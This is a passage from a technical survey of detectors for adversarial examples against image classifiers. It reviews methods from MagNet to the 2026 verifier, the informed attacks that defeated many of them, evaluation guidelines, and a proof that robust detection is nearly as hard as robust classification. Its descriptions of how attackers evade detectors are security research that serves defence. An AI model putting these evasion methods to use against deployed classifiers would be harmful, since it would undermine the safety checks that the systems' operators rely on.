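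Xu and colleagues compared the two methods' detectors at equal false positive rates. On MNIST, at 0.4%, MagNet caught 92% of adversarial images and feature squeezing 69%. On CIFAR-10, at 1.3%, MagNet caught 50% and feature squeezing 61%. An autoencoder seems to learn digits much better than photographs.

MagNet needs neither attack examples nor the classifier's internals, but it relies on the assumption that attacks push images away from the region where clean images lie. Meng and Chen thought it would be very difficult to defend against an attacker who had all the parameters. In the experiment with such an attacker, the attack ran on the classifier and one autoencoder, and accuracy dropped to about zero. When MagNet picked one of eight autoencoders at random and the attacker had to guess which, accuracy was about 81%. The experiment left out the detectors, so it doesn't show how they would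 have done against an attacker who knew them.

### Density in the hidden layers

A classifier's hidden layers summarise an image in far fewer numbers than its pixels, which makes clean data easier to model there. When an attack makes a classifier call a bird an airplane, the activations may still be unlike those of real airplanes. Reuben Feinman and colleagues measured this in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) with a kernel density estimate:

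KD(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

Here h(x) is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, and x₁, …, x_N are the training images of the class that the classifier chose for x. Each training image adds almost 1 if its activations are close to those of x and almost 0 if they are far, and the width σ sets what counts as close. A low density suggests that x may be adversarial. The score needs only clean data, but the full detector was a known-attack detector because it combined the score with a measure of the classifier's uncertainty, using a logistic regression fitted to clean and adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner later evaded it with an attack that took the density into account.

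Zheng and Hong, in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties*, fitted a mixture of K Gaussian distributions to the activations of each class c:

p(h | c) = Σₖ wₖ N(h; μ_ck, S_ck), summing over k = 1, …, K.

I-defender models each class's activations in the fully connected layers with a mixture of Gaussians. Each component has its own mean μ_ck and covariance S_ck, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The detector rejects an image if the density of its activations falls below a threshold for the assigned class. The Mahalanobis detector uses one Gaussian per class, whereas a mixture can fit a class with several clusters, such as cars seen from the front and from the side. I-defender leaves out the convolutional layers because their activations depend on where objects appear in the image. The defender needs access to the activations and has to assume that attacks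 leave them in low-density regions.

Zheng and Hong tested I-defender against an attacker who knew the detector. They added a term to the attack that pushes the activations towards a wrong class's dense region. For an iterative L∞ attack on CIFAR-10, the AUC fell to about 59% on the network and detector used to create the adversarial images. The AUC for the same images was about 83% on a second network, trained separately with its own detector. I-defender's protection thus depends heavily on keeping the parameters secret.

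An attack can also produce activations that look ordinary at each layer but do not normally follow from one another. *NIC*, by Ma, Liu and colleagues, therefore fits two sets of models to clean data. One set describes the activation values at each layer, and the other which activations in one layer usually lead to which in the next. The detector combines the outputs of all the models. It caught over 90% of examples from each of eleven attacks, including a backdoor trigger and some that imitate dirt on the lens or a change in lighting. Three rival detectors, including MagNet and feature squeezing, did well on some of these attacks and poorly on others.

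NIC's false positive rate was below 4% in most cases, but on ImageNet Ma and colleagues reported only that it was below 15%. At 15%, if one input in 1,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 150 would be real, even if the detector caught every attack. Ma and colleagues also attacked NIC with full knowledge of it. On MNIST, the successful attacks needed changes 1.4 times as large on average and took 1,200 times as long to compute. The extra computing time would discourage some attackers, but having to change a digit 40% more is a modest obstacle.

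### Testing a whole batch

Small departures from normal are easier to see in many inputs together than in one. A batch test compares a set X of clean reference images with a set Y of incoming ones and decides whether both could come from the same distribution. The usual measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are two images from the clean distribution, y and y′ are two from the incoming one, and k is a similarity that is highest for identical images. If the distributions are the same, images are on average as similar across the two sets as within them, and the result is zero. Grosse and colleagues used this measure in their batch test, and Carlini and Wagner later got adversarial examples past it.

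The threshold comes from a permutation test. The defender pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times, and computes the statistic for each split. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the random splits exceed. If both sets are clean, the real split is no different from a random one, so the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This guarantee is stronger than the one a single-image detector gets from a held-out set, but it applies only to whole batches.

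Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that the maximum mean discrepancy often misses adversarial examples because it mainly compares where the two sets are centred. Attacks can change how widely the activations spread without moving the centre much. Their first new statistic compares the spread directly. For a set Z and the activations f(z) in the classifier's last hidden layer,

V(Z) = (average similarity of f(z) to itself) − (average similarity of f(z) to f(z′)),

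and the variance discrepancy is (V(X) − V(Y))². With the Gaussian similarity that Zhou and colleagues used, every point has a similarity of 1 to itself. If pairs of clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and pairs of incoming images 0.4, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.6 and the discrepancy is 0.04.

USAD's second statistic is based on the idea that adversarial examples tend to lie close to a class boundary, where the network's response is less stable. The defender adds random noise to each image several times and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting activations. The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy between the clean set's matrices and the incoming set's. USAD combines its two statistics, written as a vector T, into TᵀS⁻¹T, where S is the covariance matrix of the two statistics, estimated from repeated samples of clean data. Weighting by S⁻¹ avoids counting evidence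 twice when both statistics share it.

On CIFAR-10, with PGD at a budget of 4/255, USAD rejected every batch of ten adversarial images. An earlier test based on the maximum mean discrepancy rejected 29% of such batches and 83% of batches of 50. Detection is harder when clean images are mixed in. In batches of 50 with ten adversarial images, USAD detected 35%, while the variance discrepancy alone detected 78%. USAD did better against attackers who knew the statistic and tried to reduce it. With ten adversarial images, it caught 82% of batches and the variance discrepancy caught 19%, presumably because suppressing both statistics at once is harder. With 30 images, USAD again caught every batch.

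These results are most relevant to a defender who expects attacks to arrive together. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, about 95% of batches of 50 contain none, and nearly all the others contain just one. USAD also needs the classifier's activations, and it works only if attacks alter their spread or stability. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes in the incoming images can alter the same properties and cause false alarms.

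### Preparing the classifier in training

A defender who controls training can also use reverse cross-entropy or trapdoors to make later attacks on the classifier easier to detect. Both methods change how the classifier is trained, but their detectors check each input at inference and do not search the training data for tampering.

Tianyu Pang and colleagues introduced reverse cross-entropy in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2018). Ordinary training minimises −log F_y(x), where F_y is the probability of the correct class y. With L classes, the reverse loss is

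−(1 / (L − 1)) Σ log Fᵢ(x), summing over every class i except y.

The loss is lowest when the classifier gives the correct class zero probability and divides the rest equally among the other classes. After training, the defender flips the signs of the classifier's raw outputs, which makes the correct class the most likely and leaves the remaining probability evenly spread. An ordinary ten-class classifier might give a cat image a probability of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.08 for "dog". The new one would ideally give 0.90 for "cat" and about 0.011 for each of the other nine classes.

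This regularity also makes clean activations cluster more tightly, so it is harder to make an adversarial image whose activations fall among them. The detector can use the kernel density above, or measure how unevenly the leftover probability is spread. Building the detector requires no attack examples, but the defender must be able to train the classifier. Pang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the density score, and found that the attacker had to change the image more to evade detection than with an ordinarily trained classifier.

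Trapdoors, from Shawn Shan and colleagues' *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020), are backdoors that the defender plants, so that a secret pattern becomes a shortcut to a chosen class. An attacker who later follows the gradients towards that class is likely to find the same shortcut, and the resulting adversarial image produces activations like those of the planted pattern. The defender stores the average activation vector S for images with the pattern, and rejects an input x if

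cos(h(x), S) > t,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and t comes from clean images. Shan and colleagues needed no adversarial examples to train the detector, but they did assume that attackers search in a way that leads to the trapdoor. They tested several attackers who knew about the defence, and Nicholas Carlini later got past it with an attack that steered away from the planted activations.

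### Comparisons with known-attack detectors

Earlier surveys had mostly compared detectors without testing them. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) reported what they describe as the first experimental comparison, which covered eight detectors and four image datasets. They also released the test framework so that others could add to it. Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten detectors, but had not measured them against one another. Aldahdooh and colleagues sorted detectors by whether they learn from adversarial examples, and attackers by what they know. Their "white-box" attacker knows the classifier but not necessarily the detector, so a good white-box score in their comparison is not evidence that a detector withstands an attacker who knows how it works. The study is now dated, since it predates the detectors of 2025 and 2026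 and many of the networks they protect.

Zheng and Hong's results on CIFAR-10 show the trade-off between the two kinds of detector most directly. They compared I-defender with Metzen and colleagues' hidden-layer network and with SafetyNet, which fits a support vector machine to the classifier's activations. Both of those detectors were trained on a strong iterative L∞ attack. The figures are percentages, and 50 is chance.

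| Detector | Iterative L∞ (training attack) | Iterative L2 | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | 98.2 | 98.7 | 69.0 | 49.3 |
| SafetyNet | 92.5 | 93.9 | 74.5 | 86.6 |
| I-defender | 81.3 | 79.4 | 87.5 | 87.6 |

I-defender was the worst of the three on the training attack and its close relative but the best on the other two attacks, and its scores varied much less. Training on a known attack is therefore worthwhile for a defender who can predict the attack. Zheng and Hong label the figures AUC, but they are probably accuracies on balanced sets, because I-defender's figures change with its threshold and a true AUC would not. The row above uses a threshold that kept 95% of clean training images. If it also kept 95% of clean test images, an accuracy of 81.3% would mean that I-defender caught about 68% of the attacks.

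### Results from 2025 and 2026

Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, improved the hidden-layer approach by first rearranging the activations. They attached a small auxiliary network to each of several layers and left the classifier itself unchanged. Each auxiliary network turns a layer's activations into a vector of length 1 and learns one direction for each class. Let θ_c be the angle between an image's vector and the direction of class c. Training lowers

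−log [ e^{s·cos(θ_y + m)} / (e^{s·cos(θ_y + m)} + Σ e^{s·cos θ_c}) ],

with the sum running over the wrong classes. The constant s sets the scale, and m is a margin. With a margin of 30°, an image that lies 20° from its own class is treated as if it lay 50° away, so training continues to pull it inwards after the classification is already correct. The classes end up in tight, well-separated groups, and a small shift caused by an attack is easier to notice.

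An existing detector then examines the new vectors. Mizrahi and colleagues used detectors including deep k-nearest neighbours, which checks an input's closest clean neighbours at each layer, and deep neural rejection, which rejects inputs that fit none of the classes. The table gives average F1 scores for three datasets and three classifiers at a budget of 8/255. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks.

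| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 84.4 | 90.9 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 72.8 | 86.4 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| The same with auxiliary networks | 76.9 | 91.7 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| Deep neural rejection | 68.9 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| The same with auxiliary networks | 79.7 | 95.1 | 88.3 | 85.8 |

The auxiliary networks helped both detectors on all four attacks. The comparison with feature squeezing is less reliable. If half the test images are adversarial, a detector that rejects everything scores 66.7, yet feature squeezing scored as low as 10.2 on one combination of dataset and classifier, so the threshold search evidently missed better settings. Replacing the two AutoAttack results that are far below 66.7 with 66.7 would raise feature squeezing's average from 69.0 to about 78, which is still below 85.8.

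Mizrahi and colleagues trained their detector without adversarial examples but chose the threshold with the highest F1 separately for each attack. A real defender would have to fix one threshold in advance and would probably do worse. The method requires access to the classifier's layers, assumes that attacks disturb the class groups there, and has not been tested against an attacker who knows about the detector.

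Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025), in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, reused the idea behind feature squeezing. They retrained a copy of the classifier on compressed images, measured how well an input matched each class's clean profile in the original and in the copy, and used the distance between the two sets of measurements as the score. The detector caught 97% to 100% of images from seven attacks on three datasets. Because they set the CIFAR-10 threshold to pass every clean test image, those images cannot also provide an independent false positive rate. They also checked that the threshold worked on attacked images. The method assumes that compression weakens the perturbation, and they report no test against an informed attacker.

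A detector from 2026 needs neither attack access nor model access to run. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, used CLIP, which represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned CLIP on labelled attacks, but this detector leaves it as it is. It works as follows:

1. Write ten captions that describe tampering, such as "An image with corrupted pixels".
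2. Compute the cosine similarity between each caption and each of 200 clean images.
3. Rescale the similarities for each caption to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Find the first principal component v, the weighted combination of captions along which the clean images vary most.
5. For a new image, compute the ten similarities, rescale them in the same way to get u, and use the score s = uᵀv.

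The AUC, averaged over seven attacks, was between 92% and 93% for three of the four classifiers and 85% for the fourth, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks that have one. On Wide-ResNet it was 99.6% for FGSM but only 78% for both Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. FGSM's changes resemble random noise, while Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool concentrate theirs along the edges of objects, where CLIP has more trouble distinguishing them from the picture. When Krakover and colleagues did not tune the Mahalanobis detector to each attack, its AUC averaged between 39% and 83% on the same classifiers.

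The choice of captions did depend on attacks, because Krakover and colleagues picked them by hand for how well they worked on validation images. They found that the obvious caption "A noisy image" was useless. They also used attacked images to choose the principal component over simpler ways of combining the similarities. For one classifier, the figures behind that choice are identical to the main results, so those results are not an independent test. The choice made little difference, since a plain average reached 91.0% and the principal component 92.5%. Krakover and colleagues did not test an informed attacker, who could download CLIP and compute gradients through the score without seeing the defender's system.

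## Testing detectors against an attacker who knows about them

A detector that catches attacks aimed only at the classifier may fail once the attacker also targets the detector. Carlini and Wagner measured the difference in 2017 by re-testing ten defences from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. They tested each against an attacker unaware of the detector, a fully informed one, and one who knew the detector's design but had neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

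Any detector should withstand the uninformed attacker, and one that cannot will fail the other two tests. The middle test is informative only when the uninformed attacker fails and the fully informed attacker succeeds, because it then shows how much the defender gains by keeping the parameters secret. To run it, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained a model on each half. They made adversarial examples against one model and counted how many also fooled the other.

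An attacker who can change an image by any amount will nearly always succeed eventually, so Carlini and Wagner also measured distortion, the average L2 distance between the original images and the altered ones. A good detector would force the attacker to make changes that people can see.

### Ten defences and their results

The table gives the results for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The last column compares the distortion a fully informed attacker needed with the distortion needed without a defence.

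| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial inputs (Grosse and colleagues) | Caught 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% at 40% false positives | Always succeeded, with 10% more distortion on MNIST |
| Separate network that examines the image | Caught 98% on MNIST; same as above on CIFAR-10 | Always succeeded, with 13% more distortion on MNIST |
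| Network on the hidden layers (Metzen and colleagues) | Caught 81% at 28% false positives on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded with 34% more distortion |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded |
| Classifier that sees only the main components | Not tested separately | Needed less distortion than against an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of the hidden layers | First stage caught 62% at 37% false positives on MNIST, and 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10 | Not tested, since it had already failed |
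| Batch test (maximum mean discrepancy) | Missed a batch of 100 images, and one of 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Not tested, since it had already failed |
| Kernel density | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded with 86% more distortion on MNIST |
| Dropout uncertainty | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, with 80% more distortion on MNIST and about five times as much on CIFAR-10 |
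| Blurring the image | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeded with no extra distortion |

Several defences failed even against attackers who knew nothing about them. Metzen's detector had caught 99% of examples from simple attacks, but most of its apparent strength came from the choice of attack. The detector based on the hidden layers' principal components chained several classifiers together and accepted an image only if all of them did. The first stage raised so many false alarms that the whole chain rejected 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

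Grosse's extra class did far better against uninformed attackers on MNIST, catching 98.5% of their examples, and the classifier labelled half of the rest correctly. It caught none of an informed attacker's examples, and their average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Keeping the trained model secret hardly helped. An attacker who knew only the design succeeded 98% of the time, with 4% more distortion than the same kind of attack needed against an unprotected model.

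The kernel density results on CIFAR-10 undermine the assumption that attacks push activations into sparse regions. For 80% of the test images, the adversarial version had a higher density than the original. On MNIST, attackers had to make larger changes to evade the detector, and people could begin to notice them. But an attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, needed no more distortion than one with full knowledge.

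Dropout uncertainty held up best. The detector runs the classifier many times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. An informed attacker must find a change that works for nearly every random setting, which is about as hard as fooling a model whose parameters the attacker does not have. Carlini and Wagner called it the only defence of the ten that they had not completely broken. Even so, on CIFAR-10 the average distortion rose fivefold to just 1.1, and the changes were still invisible.

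### Blank margins in MNIST

The detector based on principal components shows how a detector can learn a peculiarity of a dataset. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies, called components, and ranks them from most variation to least. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had observed that adversarial images have unusual weight on the lowest-ranked components. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST, where the difference from normal images was large.

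They traced the cause to the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always exactly zero because the digits sit in the middle. Because those pixels hardly vary in clean images, the lowest-ranked components consist mostly of border pixels. The last 74 of the 784 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation. An ordinary attack changes pixels everywhere, including at the border, so it shows up strongly in these components.

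The detector was therefore indirectly checking whether the margin was blank. A rule that rejected any digit with ink at the border would probably have worked about as well. The high detection rate came from how the digits had been prepared and would not carry over to other pictures. Photographs have no blank margin, and on CIFAR-10 Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the margin can leave it blank.

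### Why a weak test flatters a detector

To fool an unprotected classifier, an attacker must find an image that the classifier gets wrong, while staying within a limit on how much the image may be changed. If there is a detector, it must also accept the image. Attack algorithms search for such images, and a search can fail even when they exist. Each failure counts in the detector's favour, so a poor search makes the detector look better than it is.

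It is hard to search for an image that fools the classifier and the detector at once. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) re-tested four later detectors that had looked strong in their designers' own experiments. At a false positive rate of 5%, informed attacks succeeded almost every time against all four. Bryniarski and colleagues attribute the earlier results to what they call perturbation waste. The usual search adds the two goals into one score, with a weight that sets their relative importance. With the wrong weight, the search may use up the perturbation budget making the image look extremely normal to the detector while the classifier still gives the right answer, even though the same budget, divided differently, might have fooled both. The best weight can also change during a search,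 so trying several fixed weights does not always solve the problem.

Carlini and Wagner would have reported dropout uncertainty as a partly successful defence if they had stopped after their first informed attack. That attack used the approach that had beaten earlier detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the examples. When they changed the attack's objective, it succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

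*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested against informed attackers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless got past all thirteen recent defences they examined, some of which were detectors. Nearly all of the original papers had included an informed attack, but often one borrowed from an earlier study and not fitted to the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the original ones. They concluded that such tests cannot be automated, because no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences.

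A detector can also look strong because its threshold is wrong. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested detectors that measure how far an image's activations lie from those of clean training images. The test images were CIFAR-10 pictures with unusually large changes, at an L2 distance of about 12. One detector, which fitted a separate covariance matrix for each class, appeared to catch every image from an informed attacker. But its threshold came from the same images used to fit it, and its false positive rate on new clean images was 77%. After recalibration to a false positive rate of about 4%, it did not resist an informed attacker, and neither did any other detector of this kind in the study.

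### What a fair test requires

The fullest guidance comes from Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of principles and a checklist. The items that matter most for detectors are these:

- Say exactly what the attacker knows and may change, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
- Attack the classifier and the detector as one system, with an attack designed for that system. Off-the-shelf attacks with default settings are not enough.
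- Include attacks that played no part in training, even if the training attack was a strong one.
- Increase the budget and check that the attack succeeds more often, until it succeeds every time. If it does not, the search is probably failing.
- Show how accuracy on clean inputs changes with the threshold.

Carlini and Wagner had already asked researchers to report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, test on more than MNIST, and release their code. They had to rebuild seven of the ten defences they studied because the code for those seven was not public.

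Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy the whole checklist, and that some of the strongest known defences do not. They are firmer about attackers who are unaware of the defence, and see no justification for studying them. They write that withstanding such an attacker is a bare minimum and does not suggest that a defence will survive a stronger one. Carlini and Wagner now regret not saying this in their 2017 study, and ask others to stop citing it to support testing against unaware attackers. This position goes further than that of Miller and colleagues, who doubt that real attackers often have full knowledge of a detector.

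The guidelines let a defender keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, as long as the method for drawing them is public. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

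As of May 2026, defences still had a poor record against informed attackers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and attackers who know about them then break them. It concludes that no current defence is at once scalable, provably sound and robust in practice. Detector designers have tried to escape this cycle mainly by using fresh randomness and by training the detector on informed attacks.

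### Drawing a new detector for each input

*Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024) begins with an argument against any fixed detector. Suppose a detector catches 99.9% of adversarial examples and the attacker has a copy of the whole system. The attacker makes 3,000 examples and tests them on the copy. On average, three get past the detector, and the chance that at least one does is about 95% if the misses are independent. The attacker sends only the successful examples to the real system, so the defender never sees the failures, and the real system accepts what it receives because it behaves exactly like the copy.

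Even without a clever search, an attacker who keeps making adversarial examples will eventually get one past a fixed detector, unless the detection rate is so close to 100% that making enough examples is impractical.

Fisher and colleagues propose a large bank of detectors, from which the system draws a few at random for each input. The attacker may know every detector in the bank but cannot know which ones will be drawn, so an input that evades the attacker's copy of the system may still be caught. Each detector is a "fingerprint", the average activation of 50 randomly chosen neurons in the network's last layers. The defender keeps a fingerprint for a class if its values differ enough between clean images of that class and attacked images that the network misclassifies as that class. At test time, the system compares how likely the observed values are for clean and for attacked images. A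 simpler version uses only values from clean images, so it needs no attack examples.

With 20 fingerprints on ImageNet, the method caught between 93.6% and 98.7% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and between 98.4% and 99.9% at 5%. The tests covered two classifiers of different designs and two standard attacks, PGD and a close variant of it.

The paper assumes an attacker with full knowledge, but both attacks in its experiments targeted the classifier alone, so the results only show how well the detector catches an attacker who doesn't know about it. The case that it also resists an informed attacker depends on the claim that no attacker can find an image that passes most of the fingerprints. The results for dropout uncertainty give reason to doubt this claim. That detector also drew fresh randomness for each input, yet Carlini and Wagner found changes that worked regardless of the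 draw. An image whose activations closely matched those of a real member of the wrong class would pass nearly every fingerprint.

The experiments also used the best 20 of 100,000 sampled fingerprints. A bank large enough to make the choice of fingerprints unpredictable would have to include weaker ones, so the reported detection rates may not hold for it.

Randomness does make repeated attempts easier to notice. If each random draw has a 99% chance of catching a certain image, an attacker who sends it to the live system 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it through at least once. But this would also set off about 99 alarms, whereas trials on a private copy set off none. This helps the defender if somebody acts on the alarms. No outside group appears to have re-tested the method. Vashagh and Razavi-Far cite it in their work on a competing detector but did not include it in their comparison.

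### Training the detector on informed attacks

A defender can instead generate attacks on the detector during training and teach it to catch them, as Metzen and colleagues tried in 2017. In a later version of the idea, Xuwang Yin and colleagues trained one detector for each class of CIFAR-10 to accept clean images of that class and reject images from other classes, even those an attacker had altered to raise the detector's score. Tramèr and colleagues independently re-tested this defence. They chose it because its designers seemed to have done everything right, and at first expected it to withstand their attacks.

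Yin's group had proposed two ways to use the detectors. In the first, an ordinary classifier picks a class and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. Yin's group had reported a robust accuracy of 30% at a false positive rate of 5%, which fell to 11% under the new attack. In the second, the detectors classify the image themselves, and robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. The original attack was weaker because it also worked to raise the scores of detectors that did not affect the outcome. A classifier trained on PGD examples does better than 37% without any detector. The defence still kept some robustness, and Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could reduce the figures much further.

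Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, report much better results for their method, RADAR. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second full-sized network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. The attacker has full access to both networks and may change each pixel by up to 16/255. After training on ordinary PGD examples, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on PGD, but against informed attacks their average AUC was about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and zero on street-number photographs (SVHN) and 50 classes of ImageNet. Further training on informed attacks raised these averages to between 0.98 and 0.99. At a false positive rate of 5%, the average share of informed attacks that succeeded fell from at least 84% to at most 2%.

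These figures are probably too optimistic, because Lapid and colleagues trained on one of the two attacks that Bryniarski and colleagues had designed, then tested on both. The 2019 guidelines warn against this practice.

The results for different budgets are more worrying. A larger budget permits every image that a smaller one does, so a competent attacker must succeed at least as often with it. Yet the attacks succeeded *less* often as the budget grew, which Lapid and colleagues present as a sign of robustness. Up to 17% of attacks succeeded against some detectors at smaller budgets, so the success rates of 6% or less against those detectors at 16/255 reflect a failed search. The attack also now stops making progress after a few steps, which could result from the search getting stuck as well as from the resilience that Lapid and colleagues infer.

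They also report a "robust accuracy" of 99.8% at a budget of 8/255. This cannot be robust accuracy with detection, because that measure counts only images the classifier gets right when they are clean, and none of their classifiers reached 95% on clean images. They ran all these tests themselves, and the method needs an outside test with an attack built specifically for it.

### The signature-guided verifier of November 2026

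The newest detector of this type has lower figures and a more convincing test. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adds a second network, the verifier, which begins as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attack alters images so that the classifier picks a chosen wrong class and the verifier fails to identify the correct one. The verifier learns to recover the correct label. In use, the classifier names a class, and the system rejects the image if the verifier gives that class too low a probability. The thresholds differ by class and give a false positive rate just over 5%.

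The "signatures" are patterns of activation inside the classifier that distinguish real members of a class from images that an attack has caused the classifier to misclassify as members. The training attack uses these patterns to make its images look more like real members of the wrong class, but the finished detector does not need them.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far assume an attacker who knows both networks and the rejection rule. The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the verifier. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs.

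| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 (used in training) | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Two other L∞ attacks, same budget | 57.1–57.5% | 56.0–56.8% | 51.2–51.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner style, L2 budget 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The verifier stops a little under half of the L∞ attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each of four simpler detectors directly, 97% to 100% of attacks got through. The verifier performed about as well against the other two L∞ attacks as against the one used in training, although both rely on similar searches and one finishes with PGD.

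On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the verifier is almost useless against the L2 attack, partly because the L2 budget of 3.0 allows larger changes. Changing every value in an image of this size by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only about 1.7. Full-size STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels, so the same L2 budget allows less change per pixel, which may explain why the verifier did better there.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The protection came from adversarial training on informed attacks. Without it, 99.8% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 got through, compared with 53.8% for the full method in the same experiment. Removing the signatures improved detection, reducing the share of PGD attacks that got through from 57.2% to 51.1% in the main comparison. The signatures did help the verifier classify clean images on CIFAR-10 and, to a smaller extent,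 on SVHN.

The classifier gets 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, and the verifier stops about 43% of PGD attacks on those images, so a rough calculation gives a robust accuracy with detection of about 40%. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 46% of attacked images correctly in 2017, with no detector. The two tests differ, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far made the attacker aim for a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. An attacker who accepted any wrong class would probably lower the 40% further.

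So far only Vashagh and Razavi-Far have tested the verifier. They have released their code, so other groups can attack the verifier without rebuilding it.

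## Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

A theoretical result suggests that letting a model reject inputs helps little. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that a detector robust to every change up to a budget ε can, in principle, be turned into a classifier robust to every change up to ε/2. A similar proof works in the other direction.

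### Robust risk with and without rejection

Let C be an ordinary classifier, and let D be a classifier with a detector, so that D(x) is either a class or "reject". Write d(x, x′) for the distance between two inputs. For a random input x with correct class y, the robust risk of C is

Risk(C, ε) = Pr[ C(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ].

The robust risk with detection of D is

Risk_det(D, ε) = Pr[ D(x) ≠ y, or D(x′) is a wrong class for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ].

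Subtracting these from 1 gives robust accuracy and robust accuracy with detection. Suppose that D misclassifies 4 of 100 clean images and rejects another 6. For 15 of the remaining 90, D accepts and misclassifies at least one altered version. That makes 25 errors, so its robust accuracy with detection is 75%. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything scores zero.

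Both risks depend on whether a harmful x′ exists, and it makes no difference how hard an attacker would find it to locate.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose that D has a robust risk with detection of β at budget ε. Tramèr builds a classifier C from it, which handles an incoming input z as follows:

1. Run D on z. If D accepts z, output the class that D gives.
2. If D rejects z, search all the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that D accepts, and output the class of that input.
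3. If there is no such input, guess.

The robust risk of C at ε/2 is at most β, and C makes no more errors on clean inputs than D does.

To see why, take an image x on which D is robust, and let an attacker move it to some z at most ε/2 away. If D accepts z, the class must be right, because z is within ε of x. If D rejects z, the search is bound to find something, since x itself lies within ε/2 of z and D accepts x. The search may come across a different input w first. By the triangle inequality,

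d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so w also lies in the region where D never accepts a wrong class. D accepted w, so its class is y. C is therefore right about every z within ε/2 of x.

The budget halves because the attacker and the search each use part of the distance that D covers. If ε is 8 and the attacker moves x by 4, the search can move another 4 and stay within 8 of x. If the attacker could move x by 6, the search would need a radius of 6 to be sure of reaching x, and it might stop at an input 12 away from x, where D may accept anything.

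Error-correcting codes have the same property. A sender who repeats every bit three times transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. Two errors cannot turn one of these codewords into the other, so the receiver can detect one or two errors in a codeword. The receiver can correct only one error by choosing the nearest codeword. If 000 is sent and arrives as 010, the receiver recovers 000, but if it arrives as 110, the receiver wrongly chooses 111. In the construction above, the inputs that D accepts act as the codewords.

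### From a classifier to a detector

The converse starts with a classifier C with robust risk β at ε/2. The new detector D runs C on an input z and then searches within ε/2 of z for an input that C puts in a different class. If there is one, D rejects z. Otherwise, D outputs the class C gave z.

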